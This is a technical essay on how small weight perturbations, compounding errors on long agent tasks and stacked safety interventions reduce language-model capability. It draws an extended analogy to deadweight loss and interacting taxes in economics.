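A benchmark averages over many questions, and each has its own margin, the lead of the right answer over its closest rival. Let ρ be the share of questions per unit of margin near zero, and ρ′ the rate at which that share rises towards positive margins. An intervention that lowers every margin by a small amount d turns about ρd of the answers from right to wrong, a first-order loss. If the intervention instead shifts margins at random, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

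share of answers that flip: 0.8ρσ

fall in accuracy: ½ρ′σ²

The number of flipped answers is first-order in σ, but most flips cancel in the accuracy score because nearly as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong. With ρ = 0.1, ρ′ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, about 0.8% of answers flip and accuracy falls by 0.025 percentage points. Doubling σ doubles the flips to 1.6% and quadruples the fall in accuracy to 0.1 percentage points.

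Experiments on compressed models show this cancellation. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that wrong answers have smaller margins than right ones and so change more often. There are usually fewer wrong answers, so the flips in the two directions roughly balance. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines how rounding the weights of reward models changes which of two answers they score higher. In 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 88.9% of flipped decisions originally had a margin below twice the typical rounding noise. One 3-billion-parameter model changed 2.68% of its decisions, but its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points.

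The bell-curve assumption worked less well for language models prompted to act as judges. For one of them, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including many with large margins. Many answers can therefore change even when the average barely does, which matters to anyone who relies on particular answers.

### Basins and cliffs

Whole benchmark scores can also stay nearly flat and then drop suddenly. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* adds random noise to the weights of the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. The tests were MMLU for broad knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for programming, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Scores barely changed as the noise grew, then collapsed. The researchers call the region of stable scores a basin.

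The Qwen model's scores stayed at 84% in mathematics and 76% on MMLU up to a noise scale of 0.0015. Its programming score began to fall at a smaller noise scale. The last column of the table extrapolates from the first drop in score, assuming that the drop grows with the square of the noise scale.

| Noise scale | Programming score | Fall in points | Fall expected from the square law |
|---|---|---|---|
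| 0 | 88% | – | – |
| 0.0015 | 86% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.003 | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| 0.004 | 74% | 14 | 14 |
| 0.005 | 45% | 43 | 22 |
| 0.006 | 0% | 88 | 32 |

The close match up to 0.004 is partly luck, since these scores come from one random direction and the measurements in between are less tidy. But the scores suggest that the loss is second-order at first, followed by a collapse that nobody could have predicted from the early measurements.

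Each curve shows only one direction out of billions, so the researchers also tested whether other directions behave similarly. They drew 100,000 random samples and applied the Clopper–Pearson method, which converts a count of successes into a range for the true proportion. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen's AdvBench score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. That scale is hard to reconcile with the programming score, which had already reached zero at 0.006, or with the description of the test elsewhere, which includes steps only up to 0.003. The result is better evidence that most random directions behave alike than it is of the basin's width.

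In the most harmful direction that a gradient search found, the collapse was already complete at the smallest distance plotted, so it could be a true jump or a very steep slope. Fine-tuning directions fell between this direction and random ones. Training Qwen on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, moved its weights by a distance of 3.14, compared with about 251 for random noise at the edge of the basin. But the basin was narrower and sharper in the Alpaca direction, so random noise is a poor guide to how far ordinary training can safely go.

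Larger models had wider basins. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-parameter version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter version's. The basin of a separate 127-million-parameter model widened during pre-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues found the opposite trend in small models, but they trained theirs on far more text relative to model size, so the widening may occur earlier in training.

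### Is the cliff only in the marking?

When the researchers scored Qwen by the probabilities it gave to text, its performance changed smoothly, with no basin. An earlier study that scored models this way had also found a gradual decline, and the researchers attribute the disagreement between the two studies to the choice of score. Thresholds in the marking clearly explain part of the basin.

They doubt that thresholds explain all of it, because noise often changed the model's wording without changing the outcome. They asked Qwen for a plan to hack a government database and always took the most likely token. Nine noisy copies of the model worded their answers differently, but all of them refused. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the noise was too weak to change any token. But a test that counts every refusal as safe, whatever its wording, also has a threshold.

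Their other reasons are more speculative. Basins were wider for easier tests such as MMLU than for harder ones such as GPQA, perhaps because training reaches flat regions more easily on simple tasks. Large networks also have many weight settings that compute nearly the same thing, and these may lie close together.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that right-or-wrong marking creates the apparent jumps, while token probabilities improve smoothly. Other researchers found sharp changes even with smooth scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), the probability of the correct choice on MMLU began to rise only once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of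 Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored models on the largest loss for any single token, a continuous measure, and performance still split into two separate groups. These results show that performance can change sharply even on a smooth score, but they compare different models or stages of training, so they don't show that a small intervention on one finished model causes a jump.

A developer could remove the jumps by adding fresh noise to the weights each time the model runs. The score averaged over the noise is smooth, and the basin study applies a theorem that limits how quickly it can change as the weights move. With a noise scale of 0.003, a weight change of length 0.001 can change the average score by at most 13 percentage points. The Alpaca training moved the weights about 3,000 times as far, so the guarantee is useless for ordinary fine-tuning.

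### When every step has to succeed

On a task with many steps, a small loss of accuracy per step can cause a large drop in the success rate. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any mistake makes the whole task fail, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a 1,000-step task, lowering p from 99.9% to 99.8% lowers the success rate from 37% to 14%.

Now suppose an intervention of size x adds kx² to the error rate of each step, as the hilltop argument predicts. It multiplies the chance of completing the task by about e^(−nkx²). A developer who will give up a small share b of successful tasks can therefore afford

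x = √(b/(kn))

A task 100 times as long allows a step only a tenth as large. If safety rises in proportion to the step, the safety gain also shrinks to a tenth. The table assumes that a full step, x = 1, adds one error per 1,000 task steps, and that the developer will give up 5% of successful tasks. For comparison, the last column shows the result if the added errors were proportional to x.

| Steps in the task | Largest step, second-order cost | Largest step, first-order cost |
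|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.072 | 0.0051 |

The success rate is still smooth and its slope at x = 0 is still zero, so the hilltop argument holds, but over a range that narrows as tasks get longer. First-order losses, such as those from a classifier's false positives, are much worse. If a classifier wrongly blocked one step in 1,000 and each block ended the task, it would stop 63% of 1,000-step tasks.

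More reliable models are more sensitive to added errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level s, and derives the formula ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the model's accuracy per step. For a success rate of 50%, the horizon is about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 346 at 99.8%. An intervention that increases the error rate by about 5% of its current value shortens the horizon by about 5%. If the added error grows with the square of the intervention's size, an intervention on a model that makes a hundredth as many errors can be only a tenth as large before it shortens the horizon by the same proportion.

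### What models do on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then receives words from it and keeps a running total of their numbers. Of the models they tested in a single turn, GPT-5 could add the most numbers with at least 80% accuracy. It managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its mistakes were independent, GPT-5 made about one per 10,000 steps. One more error per 10,000 steps would halve the number of steps it could complete at that accuracy, but a test with 1,000 short questions would almost certainly miss the change.

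The mistakes are not always independent. When models answered turn by turn without writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse after a faulty one. In models that behave this way, an intervention that adds a few early mistakes also causes later ones, which do further damage if the task can survive the first few. Qwen 3 models trained to reason before answering did not become less accurate when their history contained errors.

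Reasoning models can still make more mistakes on the same steps when the task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of 24 or 48 simple calculations, with the same first 24 steps in both. In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task than on the same steps alone. For Qwen, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. If errors from an intervention also become more frequent in longer tasks, the square-root rule is too generous.

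Evidence from realistic work is harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions, fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. A model's 80% horizon should then be about a third of its 50% horizon. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that it was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the success curve alone can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve. The square-root rule would still hold for such a mixture, because an intervention that adds the same number of errors per step to easy and hard tasks of equal length reduces success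 on both by the same proportion.

### Recovering from mistakes

The rule changes if agents can correct their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model. At each step, a run with no errors has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing for good and some chance of recovering. Raising the chance of recovery from zero to 25% raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

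With r at 25%, recovery is five times as likely as failure, so only about one error in six is fatal. If a share R of errors is recovered, the fatal error rate is multiplied by 1 − R, and the allowable step grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − R). When one error in six is fatal, the factor is about 2.4.

Measured recovery rates are lower. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors made by agents operating computers and websites. The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in the computer tasks, typically within two steps, and from 32.8% in the web tasks, typically within three. These rates would enlarge the acceptable step by factors of about 1.5 and 1.2. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps in conversations that required tools, which gives a factor of 1.1. Recovery may improve with newer models. On the computer tasks in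 *When to Intervene?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

Some uncorrected errors are harmless, which also weakens the rule. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 20.6% of the tasks in which they recovered from none of their errors, compared with 60.0% when they recovered from all of them. Part of that difference may arise because the tasks with full recovery were easier. Agents also miss chances to recover. Wang and colleagues used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

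A safety intervention could also change the recovery rate, for instance by shortening the reasoning in which a model checks its work. Suppose an agent makes one error per 1,000 steps and its recovery rate drops from 55% to 50%. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps falls from 64% to 61%, even though it makes no more errors. If training never optimized recovery, this loss could be first-order.

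## What does tax theory say about many small distortions?

Governments levy many taxes at once, so economists have had to work out the combined effect of small departures from an optimum. The first small tax in an untaxed economy destroys almost no value, just as a small step from a hilltop loses almost no height. But a small tax added to existing taxes can destroy value in proportion to its size. Ten small taxes can therefore do ten times as much damage as one, a hundred times as much or none at all, depending on how they interact.

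A distortion is anything, such as a tax, that pushes choices away from the efficient point. Deadweight loss, also called excess burden, is the value a distortion destroys. When a buyer pays $1 in tax, the government gains that dollar, so no value is lost. The loss comes when the tax prevents sales of goods that buyers value at more than they cost to produce.

### The triangle

Suppose a good costs $10 to produce and sells for $10. Buyers take 1,000 units a week, and each dollar added to the price reduces sales by 20 units. A $1 tax raises the price to $11, and 20 sales disappear. Buyers valued those units at between $10 and $11, or $10.50 on average, so each lost sale destroys about 50 cents of value and the total loss is $10. In general,

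deadweight loss = ½ × tax × fall in sales

On a graph of price against quantity, this loss is the area of a triangle with the tax as its height and the fall in sales as its base. If sales fall by b units for each dollar of tax t, the loss is ½bt². A $2 tax destroys $40, because twice as many sales disappear as under a $1 tax, and the average lost sale was worth $1 more than it cost instead of 50 cents.

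The loss starts from zero because, without a tax, the last buyer values the good at what it costs to produce. A small subsidy causes the same kind of loss as a small tax. If the government pays buyers $1 per unit, they buy 20 extra units that cost $10 each to produce but are worth only about $9.50 each to them, which again destroys $10. This holds only if the untaxed price equals the full cost of production, so it doesn't apply to a monopolist's product or to one that pollutes.

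In 1844, while studying the value of public works such as roads and canals, the French engineer Jules Dupuit worked out that the loss grows with the square of the tax. Auerbach (1982), in *The Theory of Excess Burden and Optimal Taxation*, quotes his rule for calculating the loss, which is to multiply the change in consumption "by half the tax". Dupuit also noticed that a state can usually raise the same sum at two tax rates, one far more damaging than the other. In the example, taxes of $10 and $40 both raise $8,000 a week, but the first destroys $1,000 of value and the second $16,000.

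Another engineer, Fleeming Jenkin, rediscovered the triangle in the 1870s without knowing of Dupuit's work, and the statistician Harold Hotelling revived it in 1938. Economists rarely used it to estimate actual losses until Arnold Harberger showed how, and it is now called the Harberger triangle. Harberger (1964) estimated in *Taxation, Resource Allocation, and Welfare* that the US personal income tax destroyed about $1 billion of value a year by discouraging work. He thought the true figure was probably higher because the calculation ignored every other tax.

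### Adding to an existing tax

Suppose the tax is already $9 and the government raises it to $10. Sales fall by 20 units, as they did with the first dollar, but each of those units was worth between $9 and $10 more than it cost. The increase therefore causes a loss of 20 × $9.50 = $190, 19 times the loss from the first dollar.

| Tax per unit | Units sold | Revenue | Total deadweight loss | Loss added by the last dollar |
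|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 980 | $980 | $10 | $10 |
| $2 | 960 | $1,920 | $40 | $30 |
| $5 | 900 | $4,500 | $250 | $90 |
| $10 | 800 | $8,000 | $1,000 | $190 |

On the graph, the added loss is a trapezoid, made up of a rectangle and a small triangle:

added loss = existing tax × fall in sales + ½ × increase in tax × fall in sales

When the tax increase is small, the rectangle makes up almost all of the added loss and is proportional to the increase. Raising the tax from $9 to $9.50 destroys $92.50 of value, nearly half as much as raising it to $10. Auerbach describes this as a first-order loss, which occurs when a tax already exists. Starting from zero, a 50-cent tax destroys only $2.50, a quarter as much as a $1 tax. The rectangle is also the revenue that the government used to collect on the lost sales. The first dollar of tax destroys about 1 cent of value for each dollar it raises,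 and the tenth dollar of tax destroys about 31 cents for each extra dollar raised.

Two distortions can add up in this way even if only one of them is a tax. Kaplow (2019), in *Market Power and Income Taxation*, considers companies that charge more than their costs. High prices reduce what an hour's pay can buy, and income tax reduces the pay itself, so both discourage work. If the two distortions were similar in size, together they would destroy about four times as much value as either alone, so adding the second would do about three times the damage it would do by itself.

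This illustrates the square law but is not a measurement, and Kaplow warns that such reasoning can mislead when taken alone. In Kaplow's model, the same percentage markup over cost on every product has no effect on the economy if companies don't use up the resulting profits in pursuing them. The profits return to households as income, and the government can set an income tax that leaves everyone with the same choices they would have without the markups.

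### Taxes in other markets

A new tax also changes sales of goods that it doesn't apply to. Harberger called the assumption that no distortions exist elsewhere in the economy "by far the most disquieting" one behind the triangle, and derived a rule that does without it:

added loss = ½ × new tax × fall in sales of the newly taxed good + the sum, over all other markets, of existing tax × fall in sales

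A rise in sales counts as a negative fall. The second part has no factor of ½ because those markets are already taxed, so even the first lost sale destroys value equal to the full tax. Markets without taxes or other distortions add nothing, because the last unit sold there is worth only what it costs to make.

Suppose beer already carries a tax of $4 per case and the government puts a $2 tax on cider, which reduces cider sales by 40 cases. The triangle in the cider market is ½ × 40 × $2 = $40. If some drinkers switch and beer sales rise by 20 cases, the beer market gains 20 × $4 = $80, and the new tax creates $40 of value overall. If the government instead taxes something people buy along with beer, and beer sales fall by 20 cases, the $80 is a loss that adds to the $40 triangle, for a total loss of $120. Halving the new tax would quarter the triangle, to $10, but would only halve the effect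 in the beer market, to $40.

For two taxes T₁ and T₂ in an economy with no other distortions, the rule gives

joint loss = ½b₁T₁² + ½b₂T₂² + cT₁T₂

where c is the number of units by which a $1 tax on one good reduces sales of the other. The last part is the interaction term, the part of the joint loss that neither tax has alone. It is negative for substitutes such as beer and cider. Harberger points out that c is the same whichever of the two goods the government taxes, as long as we measure only how people switch between goods and leave out the effect of the tax making them poorer.

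### Goulder and Williams on the labour market

To apply the full rule, an economist has to know how a tax changes sales in every other taxed market, which is almost impossible to estimate. Most economists kept using the triangle alone, which Harberger considered a fair approximation for most existing taxes. *The Substantial Bias from Ignoring General Equilibrium Effects in Estimating Excess Burden* (Goulder and Williams, 2003) showed that the triangle is usually a poor approximation for taxes on particular goods.

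They argued that one other market, labour, matters far more than the rest. If goods respond about equally to each other's prices, each market matters roughly in proportion to the tax revenue it raises, and in most rich countries the taxes that fall on labour raise the most. A tax on cigarettes or energy makes an hour's pay buy slightly less, so people work slightly less. With a 40% tax on labour, a worker who produces another $100 keeps $60. Someone who is just willing to work for that $60 gives up leisure worth about $60, so when they stop working, about $40 of value is lost.

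In their model, households divide their time between work and leisure and spend their income on consumer goods. Firms make these goods from labour and from intermediate goods, such as energy, which go into making other products. The government returns all its tax revenue to households in payments that don't depend on how much they work or buy, so any loss that remains is deadweight loss. Leaving out a small correction for income effects, the loss from a new tax is

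loss ÷ spending on the good = ½eτ² + kmτ

where τ is the new tax as a share of the price and m is the tax rate on labour. The other two letters are elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond. A 1% rise in the good's price reduces its sales by e%, and a 1% rise in take-home pay increases work by k% if real income stays the same. The first term is the triangle and the second is the rectangle in the labour market.

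The square law is least reliable for the smallest taxes. Goulder and Williams set k at 0.25 and m at 40%, so the second term is 0.1τ. If e is 1, a 20% tax causes equal losses in the labour market and the market for the taxed good. A 1% tax causes 20 times as much loss in the labour market as in the good's own market, so the triangle is less than a twentieth of the total loss.

To test their formula, they built a more detailed simulation and fitted it to the US economy of 1995. It has four intermediate industries and six consumer industries, with no taxes on goods before the new one. They tried a cigarette tax at three rates, from 26.5 cents to $1.23 a pack, and an energy tax at three rates, the middle one roughly equal to President Clinton's 1993 proposal. For each rate they used three values of e. The table gives the results for the middle values, 0.4 for cigarettes and 0.9 for energy, in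 billions of 1995 dollars.

| New tax | Rate | Loss in the simulation | Loss by the triangle formula | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 14.1% | 0.67 | 0.15 | 22% |
| Cigarettes | 31.3% | 1.73 | 0.67 | 39% |
| Cigarettes | 65.3% | 4.26 | 2.47 | 58% |
| Energy | 2.5% | 1.20 | 0.14 | 12% |
| Energy | 5% | 2.60 | 0.53 | 21% |
| Energy | 10% | 5.83 | 1.98 | 34% |

Doubling the energy tax from 2.5% to 5% multiplied the triangle by 3.8, close to the square law's factor of four, but multiplied the simulated loss by only 2.2. The simulated loss was nearly proportional to the new tax over the whole range because most of it came from the labour market, where a small new tax barely changes the total tax on work.

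The triangle captured more than half of the loss in only three of the 18 combinations of tax rate and elasticity, and all three were cigarette taxes at fairly high rates. It captured less than a fifth in five combinations, and 8% for the lowest energy tax with the least responsive demand. Goulder and Williams' formula was within 5% of the simulated loss in most cases, and its largest error was 10%.

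These results are simulated, and they depend on the labour tax already in place. With no labour tax, the two formulas agree. With a labour tax of 20%, the triangle still gives at most two-thirds of the loss at realistic rates. Goulder and Williams also assume that the newly taxed good is an average substitute for leisure. A tax on something people use mainly in their free time would discourage work less and could even encourage it. The simulation leaves out any benefit from less smoking or pollution, so it doesn't show that these taxes are a bad idea.

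### Many low rates or one high rate

The square law favours spreading taxes across many goods if a tax on one good doesn't change sales of the others. If ten unrelated goods are like the one in the first example, a $1 tax on each raises $9,800 a week in total and destroys $100 of value, while a $10 tax on just one raises $8,000 and destroys $1,000. Auerbach also concludes that several small taxes are better than a few large ones, but adds that a government using several taxes has to consider how they affect one another.

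The best tax rates generally differ between goods. The mathematician Frank Ramsey showed in 1927 that small taxes raise a given sum with the least loss when they reduce sales of every taxed good by the same proportion. If the markets are independent, the tax rate on each good should be inversely proportional to its elasticity. For example, if demand for restaurant meals responds four times as strongly to price as demand for salt, salt should be taxed at four times the rate. This rule doesn't account for who pays, and poor households spend a larger share of their income on salt than rich ones do.

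Interactions can remove much of the advantage of spreading taxes. Suppose the government puts a $1 tax on each of n goods like the one in the first example. Each tax reduces sales of its own good by 20 units and sales of every other taxed good by 20r units, where r measures the overlap between markets. Harberger's rule then gives

total loss = $10 × (n + n(n − 1)r)

| Number of $1 taxes | No overlap (r = 0) | Slight overlap (r = 0.1) | All on one good |
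|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 10 | $100 | $190 | $1,000 |
| 40 | $400 | $1,960 | $16,000 |

With 40 taxes, an overlap of a tenth multiplies the loss by almost five. Each tax interacts with every other, so the number of interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of taxes. An economist who measured the taxes one at a time would find a loss of $10 for each and miss the loss from their interactions.

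If the goods are substitutes, r is negative and the total loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. It can't fall below zero, because no set of taxes can improve on an economy with no distortions. With ten goods, it reaches zero when r is −1/9. Each $1 tax then moves 20 units of sales from its own good to the other nine, and these shifts cancel out when all ten goods are taxed.

In Goulder and Williams' formula, spreading taxes over more goods makes the triangles smaller but doesn't reduce the loss in the labour market. A tax at rate τ raises τ times the spending on the good, so the second term equals km, or about 10 cents, for each dollar of revenue. That loss is the same whether the government raises the dollar from one good or from fifty. Even goods that seem unrelated to each other compete with leisure, so taxing any of them discourages work.

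### When a new distortion offsets an old one

The cider tax that created $40 of value is an example of what economists call the second best. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for an efficient economy can't be met, meeting the others is generally no longer desirable. If the government can't remove a tax on beer, leaving cider untaxed may do more harm than taxing it.

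Harberger gives a case with two goods, X and Y, that each cost $1 to produce. Y already carries a tax of 50 cents, and any resources that leave the production of X go into Y. Suppose each 10-cent tax on X moves two units of production from X to Y. The loss is then $10 times the square of the difference between the two taxes:

| Tax on X | Tax on Y | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
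| $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| $1.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

At 50 cents, the new tax removes the whole loss, because buyers again pay the same price for both goods, which also cost the same to produce. At $1, the loss is back to its original size. Harberger shows that the total loss from any set of taxes can be written similarly, as a sum over every pair of goods in which each term depends on the squared difference between the two tax rates. Equal rates on everything would therefore cause no deadweight loss.

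In practice governments can't tax leisure, so even an equal tax on all goods distorts the choice between goods and leisure. Harberger credits the economist Ian Little with a 1951 example in which people choose only among bread, wine and leisure. A tax on wine distorts the choices between wine and bread and between wine and leisure. A tax on bread also distorts two choices, and so does an income tax, which makes both bread and wine more expensive relative to leisure. Counting distortions therefore doesn't tell us which tax is best, so we have to measure how large they are.

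Because leisure isn't taxed, the best system usually puts higher rates on goods that people enjoy in their free time. Taxing all goods equally would miss this improvement. Kaplow finds a similar result for markups, the amounts by which prices exceed cost. Reducing one product's markup makes people better off if that markup is above a certain weighted average of the other markups, and worse off if it is below. A competition authority that looks at one industry at a time could therefore do harm by reducing a low markup.

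This theory is hard to turn into advice when nobody knows how the distortions interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that a government in this position should usually meet the ordinary conditions for efficiency wherever it can. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, because the effect of any one policy change depends on the circumstances.

Goulder and Williams knew little about how cigarette sales affect sales of most other goods, but they could still predict that an average good competes with leisure and that the existing tax on work is large. Those two facts are enough to estimate the sign and rough size of the main interaction, so not knowing how particular pairs of goods interact doesn't justify assuming that all the interactions average out to zero.

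### Why economists advise against taxing production

If every market were independent, the best tax system would put at least a small tax on every good, including intermediate goods such as steel and flour, because the first small tax in each market would cause almost no economic loss. Diamond and Mirrlees reached the opposite conclusion for intermediate goods in *Optimal Taxation* (1971). They concluded that even a government that has to use distorting taxes should keep production efficient and tax only what consumers buy or the labour they sell.

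Suppose a factory can make a chair from $10 of timber and $2 of labour, or from $5 of timber and $8 of labour by using the timber more carefully. The first method uses $12 of resources and the second $13, so without taxes the factory chooses the first. A 30% tax on timber raises the first method's cost to $15 and the second's to $14.50, so the factory switches to the second. The buyer pays $14.50, and the government collects $1.50.

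If the government instead taxes the finished chair $2.50, the factory goes back to the cheaper method. The buyer still pays $14.50, but the government now collects $2.50. The timber tax wasted $1 of resources on every chair without making anyone better off.

The general proof has the same structure. Consumers respond to the prices they face, and the government can produce any set of consumer prices by taxing final goods. It can therefore achieve anything that distorting production would achieve, without wasting output. According to Auerbach, this requires that the government be free to adjust the tax on every good except the one used as the standard for measuring other prices. Firms must also earn no pure profits, or the government must tax those profits away completely. If some taxes are fixed, distorting production can help by indirectly taxing goods that the government can't tax freely.

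*Optimal Inefficient Production* lists policies that economists have recommended based on this theorem, including free trade, equal taxation of different industries and no taxes on intermediate goods. Jacquet and Lehmann question this advice because policies that make production more efficient, such as trade agreements, can also change how much different people earn before taxes. A government that cares about inequality may then have reason to consider more than total output.

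### How taxes accumulate along a supply chain

A turnover tax applies to the full price of every sale, including sales between firms. The price each firm pays for its inputs already includes the tax from earlier sales, so when the firm sells its own product, it pays tax on that tax. Suppose the rate is 2%, each firm in the chain adds an equal share of the product's value, and every firm passes the tax on in full.

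| Firms in the chain | Total tax, as a share of untaxed cost | Deadweight loss in the final market, compared with one firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 6.2% | 9.5 times |
| 10 | 11.7% | 34 times |

Most of the total comes from taxing the same value repeatedly. With ten firms, the tax falls ten times on the value the first firm adds and once on the value the last firm adds, so the average is 5.5 times, or 11%. Compounding, or tax on tax, adds the remaining 0.7 points. The third column follows from the square law and leaves out the labour market and other taxes.

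A single tax of 11.7% on the finished product would raise about as much money and cause the same loss in the final market. The turnover tax does further damage because its total rate depends on how many firms handle the product. If two competing products cost the same to make, but one passes through two firms and the other through ten, their tax rates differ by almost nine percentage points. Buyers then switch to the first product even if they would prefer the second at equal prices.

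Firms also change how they produce. Suppose a supplier can make a part for $100, and the firm that needs it can make it for $101.50. The 2% tax raises the supplier's price to $102, so the firm makes the part itself. The firm saves 50 cents, but the economy uses $1.50 more in resources than necessary and the government loses $2 of revenue. At 1%, the supplier's price would be $101 and the firm would still buy the part.

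Goulder and Williams also allow for inputs used to make other inputs, so that a tax on one raises the prices of others. Their formula stays the same for a tax on an average input, so these links don't by themselves add to the labour-market loss. But the formula is for a new tax on one input, and a turnover tax applies to all inputs at once.

A value-added tax avoids the accumulation because each firm charges tax on its sales and reclaims the tax it paid on its inputs. Only the final buyer bears the tax, so a rate of 6.2% adds 6.2% to the untaxed cost of a product, whether two firms made it or ten. A firm therefore has no tax reason to make its own parts instead of buying them.

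## What happens when many safety interventions are stacked on one model?

Several small safety interventions can together greatly reduce a model's capability if they push it in similar directions. If the interventions are independent, their losses add up, and many weak ones do less damage than one strong one. In experiments, some losses have levelled off as interventions accumulated, while others have accelerated until the model collapsed. Few of these experiments measured each intervention both alone and in combination, which a proper test requires.

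### The stacking formula

Near an optimum, as before, an intervention that changes the parameters by a step d lowers capability by about ½d'Ad, where A is the curvature matrix. Two steps taken together lower it by

½d₁'Ad₁ + ½d₂'Ad₂ + d₁'Ad₂

The last part is the interaction term. If each step costs c alone, the interaction term equals 2cr, where r is the correlation between the steps, measured through the curvature. It runs from −1 to 1. With n interventions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if every pair has the same overlap,

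total cost = c × (n + n(n − 1)r)

This is the formula for many small taxes, with capability in place of money. The table shows the results for ten interventions that each lower capability by 0.1 points when used alone.

| Overlap r | Cost of all ten | Cost of adding an eleventh | Cost of adding an eleventh at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.025 |

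At an overlap of 0.2, the eleventh intervention reduces capability five times as much as the first, and halving its strength reduces that loss by only about half. The first ten have moved the model off its peak to a point where capability has a slope, so the next intervention has a first-order effect on capability unless it is independent of the earlier ones. That effect lowers capability if the overlap is positive and raises it if the overlap is negative.

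Even a slight overlap between interventions matters when many are stacked. The interactions among n interventions reduce capability as much as the interventions do on their own when the overlap r is 1/(n − 1), which is 0.11 for ten interventions and about 0.01 for a hundred.

Steps at right angles to each other can still overlap in their effect on capability. Suppose changes of x and y in two parameters lower capability by 50x² + 80xy + 50y² points. Raising either parameter alone by 0.1 lowers capability by 0.5 points, but raising both by 0.1 lowers it by 1.8, so the overlap r is 0.8. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.2.

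### Many weak levers or one strong one

Suppose a developer wants a fixed gain in safety and has n equally effective interventions. To first order, their safety gains add up even if the interventions overlap. If the interventions are independent, each provides 1/n of the gain and causes 1/n² of the capability loss that a single intervention would cause if it provided the whole gain, so the total loss falls to 1/n. In the example, one intervention at ten times its normal strength would lower capability by 10 points, while ten interventions at normal strength would lower it by 1 point.

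With overlap r, using n interventions reduces the capability loss only to r + (1 − r)/n of the loss from using one. At r = 0.2, ten interventions cause 28% as much loss as one, and a hundred still cause about 21%.

Spreading the work across many interventions does not help in the same way when losses are first-order, as they are for classifiers that block requests. If ten classifiers each wrongly block 0.5% of legitimate requests, together they wrongly block up to 5%. The total is lower if they block some of the same requests, because each blocked request counts only once.

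### How far the comparison with taxes goes

The algebra for stacked safety interventions is the same as for multiple taxes, and the overlap between their effects may typically have the same sign. Taxes on unrelated goods all discourage work, and safety measures with unrelated aims could likewise all weaken one general skill, such as following instructions.

But a developer can retrain the whole model for all its safety aims at once, letting every parameter readjust, whereas a government can't rebuild an economy around its taxes. A developer can also measure overlap in advance by testing interventions on copies of the model. If two interventions cost C₁ and C₂ alone and C₁₂ together, then

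r = (C₁₂ − C₁ − C₂) / (2√(C₁C₂))

Testing ten interventions alone and in pairs takes 55 tests, ten for the single interventions and 45 for the pairs. Most benchmarks are too noisy to detect a drop of 0.1 points, so the developer would need a more sensitive measure, such as next-word loss. Young suggests measuring the safety and capability directions inside the model before safety training begins, and using them to decide which safety aims to pursue together.

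### Steering towards several behaviours

The simplest way to steer towards several behaviours is to combine their vectors into one. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) was an early attempt at this, combining vectors for five behaviours, including short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and sycophancy, in eight ways on Llama 2 7B Chat. Only short-sightedness changed substantially in the intended direction, and some combinations made the model give the same answer to almost every question.

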